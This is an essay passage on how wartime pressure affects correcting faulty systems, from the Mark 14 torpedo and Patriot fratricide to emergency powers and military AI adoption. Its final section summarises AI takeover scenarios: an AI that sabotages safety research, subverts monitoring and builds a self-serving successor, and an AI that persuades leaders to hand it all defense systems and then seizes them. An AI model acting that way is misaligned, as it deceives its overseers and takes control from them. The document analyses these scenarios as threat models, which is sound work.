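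In October 1941 the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, found signs that the Mark 14 torpedo ran four feet too deep, but did not tell the submarine commands. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines in Australia fire torpedoes through fishing nets and measure the holes. He had no specific approval for the test, and a second Naval Submarine League article calls it "career risking". The Bureau of Ordnance disputed his method and did not accept that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep until August, after the head of the Navy intervened.

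Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded too early. Their magnetic exploder, meant to detonate under a ship's keel, behaved differently around the world because the earth's magnetic field varies. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable it in the summer of 1943. (Cox and the Naval Submarine League date the order to June 24, the Bureau's history to July 24.) Disabling it exposed the third defect, in the firing pin, which often jammed when a torpedo hit squarely. On July 24 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker, and only the first two salvos produced explosions. The captain brought one torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's men fired other torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, found the cause and made a lighter pin.

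The time to notice the fault, *n*, was short, because captains suspected the torpedoes within weeks. The time to restore a working weapon, *r*, was also short, since captains could allow for a known depth error by changing a setting. Almost all of the roughly 20 months went into *d*, persuading officials to act.

Official resistance also made the evidence less reliable. Sargo's captain got into trouble for disabling his magnetic exploders. Other captains disabled theirs in secret, and some exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. A report from the Pacific submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of the contact exploder among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. The Bureau concedes in its history that such reports were inaccurate, but they supported its confidence in the weapon.

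Even so, the Mark 14 supports the view that war exposes failing systems, because its defects had been harder to recognize in peacetime. In a 1938 exercise off California, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of rough handling. After the wartime failures, the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device without testing it in conditions close to battle. The German navy's torpedoes had very similar defects, and its commander had four senior officers court-martialed. In the U.S. Navy, some of the captains whose torpedoes had failed lost their commands.

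The test recorder is the closest parallel with AI, because a model used to check another model trained on the same data may make the same mistake and so agree with it. But the submariners also had an unusually clear signal, because they could tell whether a tanker had exploded.

### Patriot and the correction that failed

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 also failed visibly, but an earlier war had made the Army trust the system more. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's automatic mode, the battery fires unless someone stops it. Engineers took this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army introduced it in 1984 with instructions that crews not use automatic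 mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery hit one. The Army concluded that it could rely on the automatic mode, and afterward gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this but could not persuade anyone.

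The 2003 war was a harder test. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software mistakes a share *f* of friendly flights for missiles, the chance that a test with *N* flights shows no mistake is

(1 − *f*)^*N*

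Suppose *f*, the rate at which the software mistakes a flight for a missile, is one in 10,000. A peacetime test with 1,000 flights would have a 90 percent chance of finding no mistakes. Over 41,000 flights the software would make about four, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. The rate is hypothetical, and many of those sorties never came near a battery, but the example shows how heavy wartime use can reveal a rare fault that testers miss.

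The first plane hit was a British Tornado, on the night of March 22. According to The Register (2004), British investigators found that the plane's identification signal had failed, and that the ground crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology, and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognize the plane. Within days, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

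On April 2 radar interference produced a track of a missile that did not exist. The batteries had been keeping their launchers off ready as a safety measure, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered them to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found an American F/A-18. Hawley calls such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

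The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that missile attacks often leave too little time to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The military stopped the accidents within two weeks of the first one by giving up the defense the batteries were there to provide.

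The lasting correction took much longer. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as finding that the fault was "not exactly a surprise" and being puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. According to SpaceNews, the same board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". That may help explain the neglect, since officials have less reason to repair a weapon that does its main job well. By 2017 the Army had added checks on the decision to fire and taught crews that the system could be wrong. But Hawley reports that it had not lengthened training much, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

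### What a pause costs

People can gain time to correct a system they doubt by stopping it. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic also paused some training that year. Competition between AI companies therefore doesn't always prevent a pause. But a company can resume a training run from a saved copy, and the models it already sells keep working. The company loses money and perhaps its lead while it waits.

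Pausing a system in combat can get people killed within minutes. *In Kyiv, the street makes its voice heard* (Pley and Dix, 2026) reports that Russia fired more than 40 missiles at the city in 50 minutes before a July 2026 protest. A commander there who took an air-defense system out of use for a week, as the Americans effectively did with Patriot, would leave people undefended. The Pentagon removed Claude slowly for a similar reason, since officials wanted the model gone but wanted its work to continue.

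A planned attack on a fixed building, like the one at Minab, is seldom as urgent as air defense, but staffs may bring the habits of air defense to it anyway. In *Governing Acceleration*, an essay in Oxford Political Review, the undergraduate Anisha Mohammed argues that when software offers a confident recommendation, officers look reckless if they disagree and incompetent if they wait. To restore delay, she proposes that leaders require human review before a conflict escalates, set a waiting period for the riskiest decisions, and appoint independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations.

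Such rules would preserve some slack during a war. A commander under pressure will want to waive them, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board exists to waive rules that cause delay. Still, Admiral Blandy imposed stricter torpedo testing in the middle of World War II, when submarines needed every torpedo they could get. He did so after embarrassing failures, which suggests that officials may accept delay once they have seen the harm haste can cause.

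### Who may object during a war

Workers and voters can also force a correction, but governments at war often restrict strikes and elections. Britain postponed the general election due in 1940 until 1945 and effectively banned strikes. When coal miners at Betteshanger in Kent struck anyway in January 1942, courts jailed three union officials and fined about a thousand miners. The miners stayed out, and the government soon released the officials because it needed the coal and had nobody else to mine it.

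Ukraine's martial law bans elections, strikes and mass gatherings, but in July 2026 people gathered to protest Fedorov's dismissal as defense minister. Within days, protests had taken place in more than 17 cities, according to Mondo's *Protesti se šire Ukrajinom* (2026). The crowds also demanded the removal of the army chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who had clashed with Fedorov. Deccan Chronicle's *Ukrainians Take to Streets Again, Demand Army Chief’s Removal* (2026) describes a combat medic who had lost part of a leg and carried a sign that read "Can not stand. Will not stay silent".

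Zelensky did not bring Fedorov back, but he dismissed Syrskyi on July 21, six days after Fedorov announced his departure, and replaced him with a widely respected general. This met one of the protesters' original demands, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Thousands of Ukrainians gather for a march in downtown Kyiv* (2026). Few governments at peace replace a senior commander so quickly under public pressure, but a government at war has reason to listen because it depends on its soldiers' morale.

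However, Fakti's *25 days of protests in Kiev over Mykhailo Fyodorov* (2026) reports that police detained the administrator of a main Telegram channel for the protests, and that the channel's chat then disappeared. Protesters also complained about limits on what soldiers may say about their own units. Soldiers are the first to see a targeting program or drone fail, as submariners were with the Mark 14 torpedo, so silencing them would hide faults in AI as well as bad commanders.

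The protesters also wanted more technology. One slogan called for fighting with drones and not with blood, and *Rallies calling for Fedorov's reinstatement continue* (2026) lists strengthening the army with drones and other innovations among their demands. The largest wartime protests in Ukraine thus pushed toward faster adoption, for the good reason that machines can be lost in place of soldiers. As Jedlička recognizes, people may speed up AI's progress as well as slow or prevent it. Even people who resist AI because it takes their jobs may demand it to keep their children out of combat.

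### The correction-time calculation

These cases show how war can change each part of the condition *n* + *d* + *r* < *H*. Suppose that in peacetime people need two years to notice a problem, two to decide what to do and one to restore control, so correction takes five years. If the handover takes ten, as adoption from 10 to 50 percent did on the slow curve used earlier, people correct the problem with five years to spare. If war triples the pace, the handover takes 3.3 years and the same correction comes 1.7 years too late. The table adds three ways war could also change the time needed for correction.

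| Case | Notice | Decide | Restore | Total | Handover | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| War speeds only the handover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 | No |
| Combat exposes the fault and officials act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Officials would act, but secrecy hides the fault | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | No |
| Combat exposes the fault, but officials resist | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | No |

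All the durations are invented and given in years. The last row resembles the Mark 14, with early suspicion and slow acceptance, and it misses by only a few months. A small change in any of the numbers could reverse the result, so the model doesn't establish whether war helps overall. In the model, noticing a problem quickly isn't enough if officials take as long to decide as they did in peacetime.

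The third row is also less safe than it looks. It assumes that the fault is visible from the first day. If the fault appears only after *x* years, correction succeeds when

*x* + *n* + *d* + *r* < *H*

With the numbers in that row, *x* has to be less than 1.3 years. Patriot's automatic mode had been in service for far longer than that before it killed anyone. *r* may also increase if the staff have lost the skills to work without the system. Even if a fault were visible from the start, restoring control would have to take less than 2.3 years.

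The historical cases are also subject to survivorship bias. Historians can study the Mark 14 and Patriot because someone found the faults and survived to document them. Jedlička writes that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns that this record has the same bias and does not guarantee that they will do so with AI.

### Failures the enemy does not punish

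Combat exposes only some kinds of failure. Commanders notice when a torpedo misses or a drone cannot recognize a tank, because such failures lose battles. But the main worry in accounts of gradual disempowerment is that institutions will slowly stop serving the people they are meant to serve, and this can happen to an army that still fights well.

Software that helps a government choose whom to draft could fill every quota on time, partly by selecting people who are unlikely to appeal. Officials could take a program that finds saboteurs from phone records and also use it to find critics of the war. Neither problem would give the enemy an advantage. Users would report that the systems work, and the government would have reason to give the systems more tasks. Combat could even make them harder to question, because officials could say that the war had tested them.

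Combat exposes drift that weakens the army. If a ministry lets contractors overcharge for bad shells, soldiers at the front will complain. In July 2026 Fedorov suggested that his efforts to make arms buying more transparent may have contributed to his dismissal, the Kyiv Independent reports. If he was right, the fault in procurement would hurt both soldiers and taxpayers, and help the enemy. But nothing ensures that failures that harm the public will usually weaken the army too.

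Patriot falls somewhere between them. It did its main job, stopping missiles, but endangered the pilots it was supposed to protect. The Army learned of the fault because the victims were its own allies and colleagues. When the people harmed are poor conscripts, refugees or foreign civilians, a system can run much longer before anyone with power treats the harm as a malfunction.

The people affected can still report it themselves, if they are free to. In Ukraine the protesters complained about mobilization and how commanders treated soldiers, problems that Russian attacks alone would not have brought to Zelensky's attention. Voting is the broadest way for people to say whether the state still serves them, but the war restricts voting more than protest. Fedorov's support waned after he called for a wartime election, according to The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI*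 (2026), because most Ukrainians oppose voting during the war. They have sound reasons, with soldiers at the front and millions of people abroad, but until the fighting stops they cannot vote out a government whose systems work against them.

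## What is undone when a war ends and what stays

Most Ukrainians accept a wartime ban on elections partly because they expect to vote again when the fighting stops. People may accept handing functions to AI in wartime for the same reason. Peace should make it easier to return those functions to humans, because slower methods no longer give an enemy an advantage, returning soldiers need work, and legislators have time to review what the emergency changed. Economists have studied whether governments reverse wartime changes once peace returns, mostly by tracking public finances.

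### Displacement and the ratchet

British government spending per head peaked in each world war, then settled at a higher level than before the war. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, called this the displacement effect. They thought that voters' idea of a tolerable tax burden holds spending down in peacetime. A war pushes taxes past that limit, people get used to paying them, and the government finds other uses for the money. They also concluded, in *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories* (1961), that neither the ordinary pressures on spending nor the continuing costs of war fully explained these lasting increases.

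The American economist Robert Higgs widened the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His ratchet effect is the tendency of government powers and spending to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterward. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, stress that his account depends on ideology and the limits on government as well as the crisis itself. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, what stays includes new bureaus, larger budgets, and changed attitudes about what a government may do to its citizens. The changed attitudes are the hardest of these to measure and the most relevant to the question about AI, which is more about who makes decisions than how much anyone spends.

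If *P* is the wartime peak, *A* the level after the war, and *B* the level that peace would have produced by then, the share of the increase that stays is

*θ* = (*A* − *B*) / (*P* − *B*)

In *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024) put American federal taxes at 9.8 percent of GDP in 1941, 17.3 percent in 1943 and 14.7 percent in 1946. If taxes would have stayed at their 1941 level without the war, about 65 percent of the increase caused by the war remained in 1946. If they would have reached 13 percent without it, only about 40 percent remained. Most of the dispute is about *B*, the level taxes would have reached without the war, which nobody can observe.

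The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), thinks most government growth would have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also well on the way to becoming larger before 1914. The same objection applies to AI. Polish companies have adopted it faster than Ukrainian ones, so a wartime handover to AI that nobody reverses may have happened a few years later anyway.

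Statistical tests partly support the ratchet. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, used British data going back to 1836 and found four sudden shifts in government spending as a share of GDP, only two of which coincided with major social upheavals. *Measuring the Effect of Structural Change on Long-Term Public Expenditure Growth* found that American spending behaved differently before and after 1945, but a single break at that date cannot separate the effect of the war from that of the New Deal or the Cold War.

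Roel Beetsma, Alex Cukierman and Massimo Giuliodori estimated separate effects for rises and falls in American defense spending. Granese and colleagues repeated that test for 1931 to 2002 and found that federal taxes rise by about 0.25 points of GDP for each point that defense spending rises, but fall by only 0.04 points for each point that it falls. If defense spending rose by 30 points during a war and then fell by the same amount, taxes would end up about six points higher. Payments to households also rose after the Second World War by more than they had fallen during it. That part of the ratchet disappears when Beetsma and colleagues leave out that war and its aftermath, so the best American evidence comes largely from one war.

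In the newer, unpublished study, the ratchet also appears only when the economy is growing well. After 1945 the United States could afford to keep what it had built. A country that ends a war poor might have to cancel its AI contracts, or it might cut staff and keep the software because the software is cheaper.

### The United States after 1945

Budget totals do not show which practices survived. The table sorts seven American wartime measures by what became of them.

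| Measure | Began | After the war | Earlier way to return to | End date in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press censorship | December 1941 | Ended August 1945 | Yes | Yes |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Closed November 1945 | Yes | Yes |
| Price controls | 1942 | Mostly ended November 1946 | Yes | Yes |
| Rationing | 1942 | Gasoline ended August 1945, sugar June 1947 | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale military funding of civilian research | June 1940 | Continued, from 1946 through the Office of Naval Research | Yes | No |
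| Classification by presidential order | March 1940 | Extended to civilian agencies in 1951 | Partly | No |
| Payroll withholding of income tax | 1943 | Still in force | Not for most taxpayers | No |

The laws behind the first four ran out on a fixed date or with the war, though Congress extended some of them. These expiry dates only partly explain why the four ended. Car makers wanted to sell cars again, and they still had their designs, dealers and customers. Price controls had defenders because consumers gained from them. When the controls lapsed at the end of June 1946, prices rose more than 5 percent in a month, and Congress restored the controls. Ranchers then kept cattle off the market, meat disappeared from the shops, and President Truman gave up meat controls in October and most other price controls in November.

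Rent control had an end date too, but tenants were numerous and wanted to keep it. Congress kept extending it, New York State took over the controls in its own state in 1950, and they still cover thousands of New York apartments.

Payroll withholding faced no such opposition. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did by 1945. Before the war, people paid once a year on the previous year's income, which would not have worked for millions of workers with no savings. Broad withholding from wages began with the Victory Tax, which was supposed to end with the war. In 1944 Congress instead merged that tax into the ordinary income tax and kept withholding. The economist Milton Friedman, who had worked on withholding at the Treasury, said decades later that he did not apologize for it in wartime but wished there were some way to abolish it.

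Military research is a harder case, because the universities could have gone back to doing without federal money. They did not want to, and the Navy wanted their work. The wartime research office closed in 1947, but its successors copied its contracts. Officials also had their own reasons to keep classification, and in 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

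Three things seem to have mattered: whether anyone powerful gained from keeping the measure, whether the old way still existed, and whether the law set an end date. Seven cases cannot show which mattered most, particularly as the three tend to occur together. The Cold War is also a rival explanation for why military research and secrecy survived. Its effect is clearest in the draft, which lapsed in March 1947, as the law provided, and which Congress brought back fifteen months later because of the Soviet Union.

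In January 1946, American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated to be sent home, and their families pressed Congress to bring them back. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. If a military hands planning to software during a war, people are unlikely to demonstrate afterward to have it switched off, and a staff cut by the same proportion would rely on the software more.

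### Emergencies that renew themselves

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was still legally under emergencies that presidents had declared in 1933 and 1950. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary, according to a message to the House in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

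The one-year rule has ended very few emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of these in the previous year, and the status of several others is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48. On August 27 President Trump added another, covering foreign equipment for the power grid, according to Kommersant. At least 30 were in force in February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019). The Brennan Center marks only one emergency, concerning Russian uranium, as having expired under the rule, and President Obama had already replaced it with a new emergency that served the same purpose.

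The oldest national emergency still in effect began in November 1979, when Iranians held American embassy staff hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks for the 25th year in a row. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under President George W. Bush, on the related sanctions powers. She wrote that nobody decided the powers should be permanent, but letting them lapse was "unthinkable" and "it became permanent anyway". She adds that officials have since used them for purposes their drafters did not have in mind, including fentanyl and Venezuela.

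The 1976 law originally let Congress end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president this way, so ending an emergency over a president's veto now takes two thirds of each house (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution. Courts can more easily limit what a president does with an emergency than end it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not allow Trump's global tariffs, but he renewed the emergency behind them in March.

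Emergency powers from one war can also affect AI in another. When Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, he relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Congress let the act's price and wage controls lapse in 1953 but has kept renewing the government's power to direct industry. Diamond points out that an emergency declaration also lets the government waive the act's limits on investing in domestic industry. Trump has used his 2025 energy emergency to waive them, although he declared it a year before the war with Iran disrupted energy markets.

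### End dates that worked

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let investigators demand business records. Congress gave it an end date and then extended it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The section lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress revived it without the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. The end date gave critics a vote without having to force one. But it achieved little for the first twelve years, while most of those voting did not know how the agency was using the law.

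Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. The disease had become less dangerous by then, so this was an easier test of such limits than a rivalry between states that never formally ends would be.

These laws differ from the National Emergencies Act in who must approve an extension. Agencies needed a majority in Congress to keep their Patriot Act powers, while the president can keep emergency powers by signing a renewal notice. An end date seems to work when someone other than the user of the power has to agree to an extension and knows enough to refuse.

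### Sorting wartime AI

By all three tests, Maven is likely to stay after the war. The Pentagon wants it for budgets and supplies as well as strikes, and NATO bought a version in 2025, so it has buyers whatever happens with Iran. It has replaced older data systems and much of the work of large targeting staffs. Car makers in 1945 wanted the emergency to end so that they could return to their own business, but Palantir and the AI companies have no such reason, because the wartime product is part of their normal business.

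Military AI contracts have end dates. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, which runs to 2029, to about $1.3 billion. The Army signed a separate agreement with Palantir that can last ten years, and Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for two years. When officials renew a contract, they normally consider whether the price is fair and whether another supplier would do better. They don't consider whether people should take the work back unless somebody writes that question into the contract.

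Ukraine's drone software is less certain to stay in use on the same scale. The army will need far fewer drones after a ceasefire, and it still has people who can fly them. But the software's makers will look for buyers abroad, and an army that is discharging soldiers may want more automation along the border. The assistant in Diia will probably survive because it saves citizens a trip to a government office, but it has taken over little authority.

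Rules for adopting AI are easier to cancel than AI systems are to remove. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and a later president could cancel Hegseth's 30-day rule or Memorandum 11 as quickly. Neither has an end date, and their many deadlines set when officials must start. Some oversight does expire, such as the Pentagon's overdue committee on advanced AI, which Congress scheduled to close at the end of 2027.

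The Pentagon's own review rules are a better precedent. They required officials to reissue or cancel the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons after ten years, and officials issued a revised version in January 2023. Ten years is a long time in AI, but the rule did make them review the directive.

Ukraine has gone further in tying its wartime rules to the war. Parliament must renew martial law, usually every 90 days, and the government's simplified rules for buying weapons apply while it lasts. When it ends, the ordinary purchasing rules should return, but the drones, targeting models and companies that the army paid for under the wartime rules will remain.

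## What written scenarios assume about crisis and handover

No government has yet lost the ability to take decisions back from AI, so accounts of how a crisis could cause this are hypothetical. Most of the detailed scenarios involve a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They differ over how much harm a crisis could do by itself and how much would require an AI that deceives its makers.

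### One race with two endings

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In February 2027 China steals one of these systems. The US president responds with cyberattacks on OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. No war follows, but by August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, which still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

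By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 and making a year's progress in AI methods every week. Its researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it may have been sabotaging the work. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

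In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and senior officers put aside their discomfort about taking people out of decisions. Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The military handover therefore comes after people have lost control. Rivalry contributed to that loss earlier, by giving the committee a reason not to stop.

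In the slowdown ending, only two committee members vote differently, but that reverses the 6–4 decision. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and the copies contradict one another when researchers question them separately. OpenBrain then shuts the model down and restarts an older one. It regains control quickly because the older model is still available.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also relies on emergency powers. The president uses the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent, and the company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and executives. They mostly use it well,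 but everyone else has to rely on their goodwill. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they recommend neither ending.

In both endings the rival sets a second deadline for correction. Suppose the follower is *D* months behind and advances at a steady speed *f*, while the leader slows to speed *v*. The follower catches up after

*t* = *D* × *f* / (*f* − *v*)

months, or never if *v* is at least as high as *f*. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would catch up in two months. If OpenBrain slowed to half of DeepCent's speed, it would have four. In August DeepCent's AI makes its research ten times faster, and the safer model that OpenBrain builds after shutting down Agent-4 makes its own research 20 times faster. At those speeds, OpenBrain would keep its lead. DeepCent would be speeding up too, so the real margin would be smaller, but the committee has more choices than racing or surrendering the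 lead.

### Emergency powers and a lost chipmaker

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, opens with a scenario in which governments take control of AI early. In late 2026 OpenAI announces an AI more capable than the smartest people, and the Supreme Court allows the government to seize such systems. In 2027 China announces its own, developed partly through theft, and the US government uses emergency powers to take over OpenAI. Three years of extraordinary economic growth make nearly all Americans rich while both countries prepare for war.

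The American AI urges U.S. leaders to give it access to all defense systems, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack. On May 27, 2030, it takes full control of those systems. Within 12 hours the Chinese AI judges an attack almost certain and responds. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which returns humanity to roughly seventeenth-century conditions. A rule forbids AIs from harming humans, and neither AI harms people directly.

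In Zweibelson's scenario, the American AI's warning could be sincere, and the leaders who act on it could be behaving reasonably. Until the last day, the scenario resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people grow richer as they lose influence.

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* borrows the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent, but in its scenario crisis slows AI down. The destruction of TSMC sets back both the United States and China, and new chip factories take more than four years to build. Computing power is therefore capped for about five years, although both companies still release better models.

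A chip shortage would not necessarily slow the handover. During the war with Iran, the American military expanded its use of Maven with models that already existed, and it could do the same in a shortage. A government might also reserve scarce chips for the armed forces, as the War Production Board did with steel.

| Scenario | Trigger | What people hand over | Time allowed | Why nobody reverses it | Does the AI deceive its makers? |
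|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Theft of a model, and a rival two months behind | AI research, then weapons and military decisions | About three months, from the first warnings to the end of 2027 | Fear of losing the lead, then AI that has subverted its own monitoring | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | Control of superintelligence, to a small committee | Weeks to stop Agent-4 | The committee controls the strongest AI | Agent-4 does, until researchers catch it |
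| Zweibelson | A Chinese breakthrough and an "AI Cold War" | All American defense systems | Three years before the handover, 12 hours after it | The two systems destroy each other and the technology people would need | Not stated |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Destruction of TSMC | Longer business tasks, as models improve | About five years of limited computing | The chip shortage postpones the problem | Not needed for the delay |

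Only the race ending needs an AI that exploits the crisis for its own purposes. Better lie detection might have saved the people in that ending, because two more votes would have been enough. Lie detection would not have helped in Zweibelson's scenario if the American AI was honest. People there would have needed a limit on how much of the country's defense any one system could run. Christiano's essay contains both kinds of failure, which may be why people read it so differently.

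Each scenario also depends heavily on one assumption. The race ending assumes that automated research makes progress about 50 times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly come up to five times slower or faster. At those extremes, the committee's three months would become 15 months, enough for a serious investigation, or 18 days. The slowdown ending assumes that people can still catch a deceptive AI that does better research than they do. Zweibelson assumes that each AI would treat the other's defenses as a reason to strike immediately. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* assumes that better methods can't make up for missing chips.

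### What a coherent story can show

A scenario can show that each step in a sequence of events could plausibly lead to the next. Writing one also exposes questions that a general argument can leave out, such as who would vote to keep using a suspect system. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and think it worthwhile for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan.

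But coherence says little about likelihood. If a story needs *k* steps, and each has probability *p* once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has probability

*p*^*k*

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as written. The outcome can still be much more likely than any one scenario, because other sequences may also lead to it. *AI 2027* reaches opposite endings from the same facts, a reminder that those facts alone do not settle the outcome.

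In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace and that most of the other predictions were on track. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 49, ending in spring 2029. When the scenario was published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

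The grade covers the part of the story they considered best grounded and little of the politics. The politics of 2026 have already differed from the scenario, in which slow procurement still holds back military adoption late in the year and no war has sped it up.

Scenarios can also affect what they describe. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by people expecting superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Officials who believe a two-month lead will decide the future may likewise skip tests to protect it, and their rivals will see a race. The same story could instead make officials more cautious.

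According to Axios, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. The last measure is the opposite of the merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Crises between rivals have sometimes led to restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments set up a direct line. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China approaches the United States about arms control in 2027 without success. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system. But the existing AIs propose the deal and design the new system to serve themselves, so the peace agreement completes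 the handover.

Real governments have made a few modest agreements. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No crisis prompted the statement, and it included no way to check compliance. It covers the decision but not the warnings a leader would rely on. Petrov doubted such a warning in 1983, and a government could automate his job without breaking the commitment.

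The AI-incident channel is more closely connected to actual accidents, as it came two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced it on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Before the summit, Trump said of the technology that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

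A channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other is useful only if their governments learn of the incidents. The technology analyst Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies disclose serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension if it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

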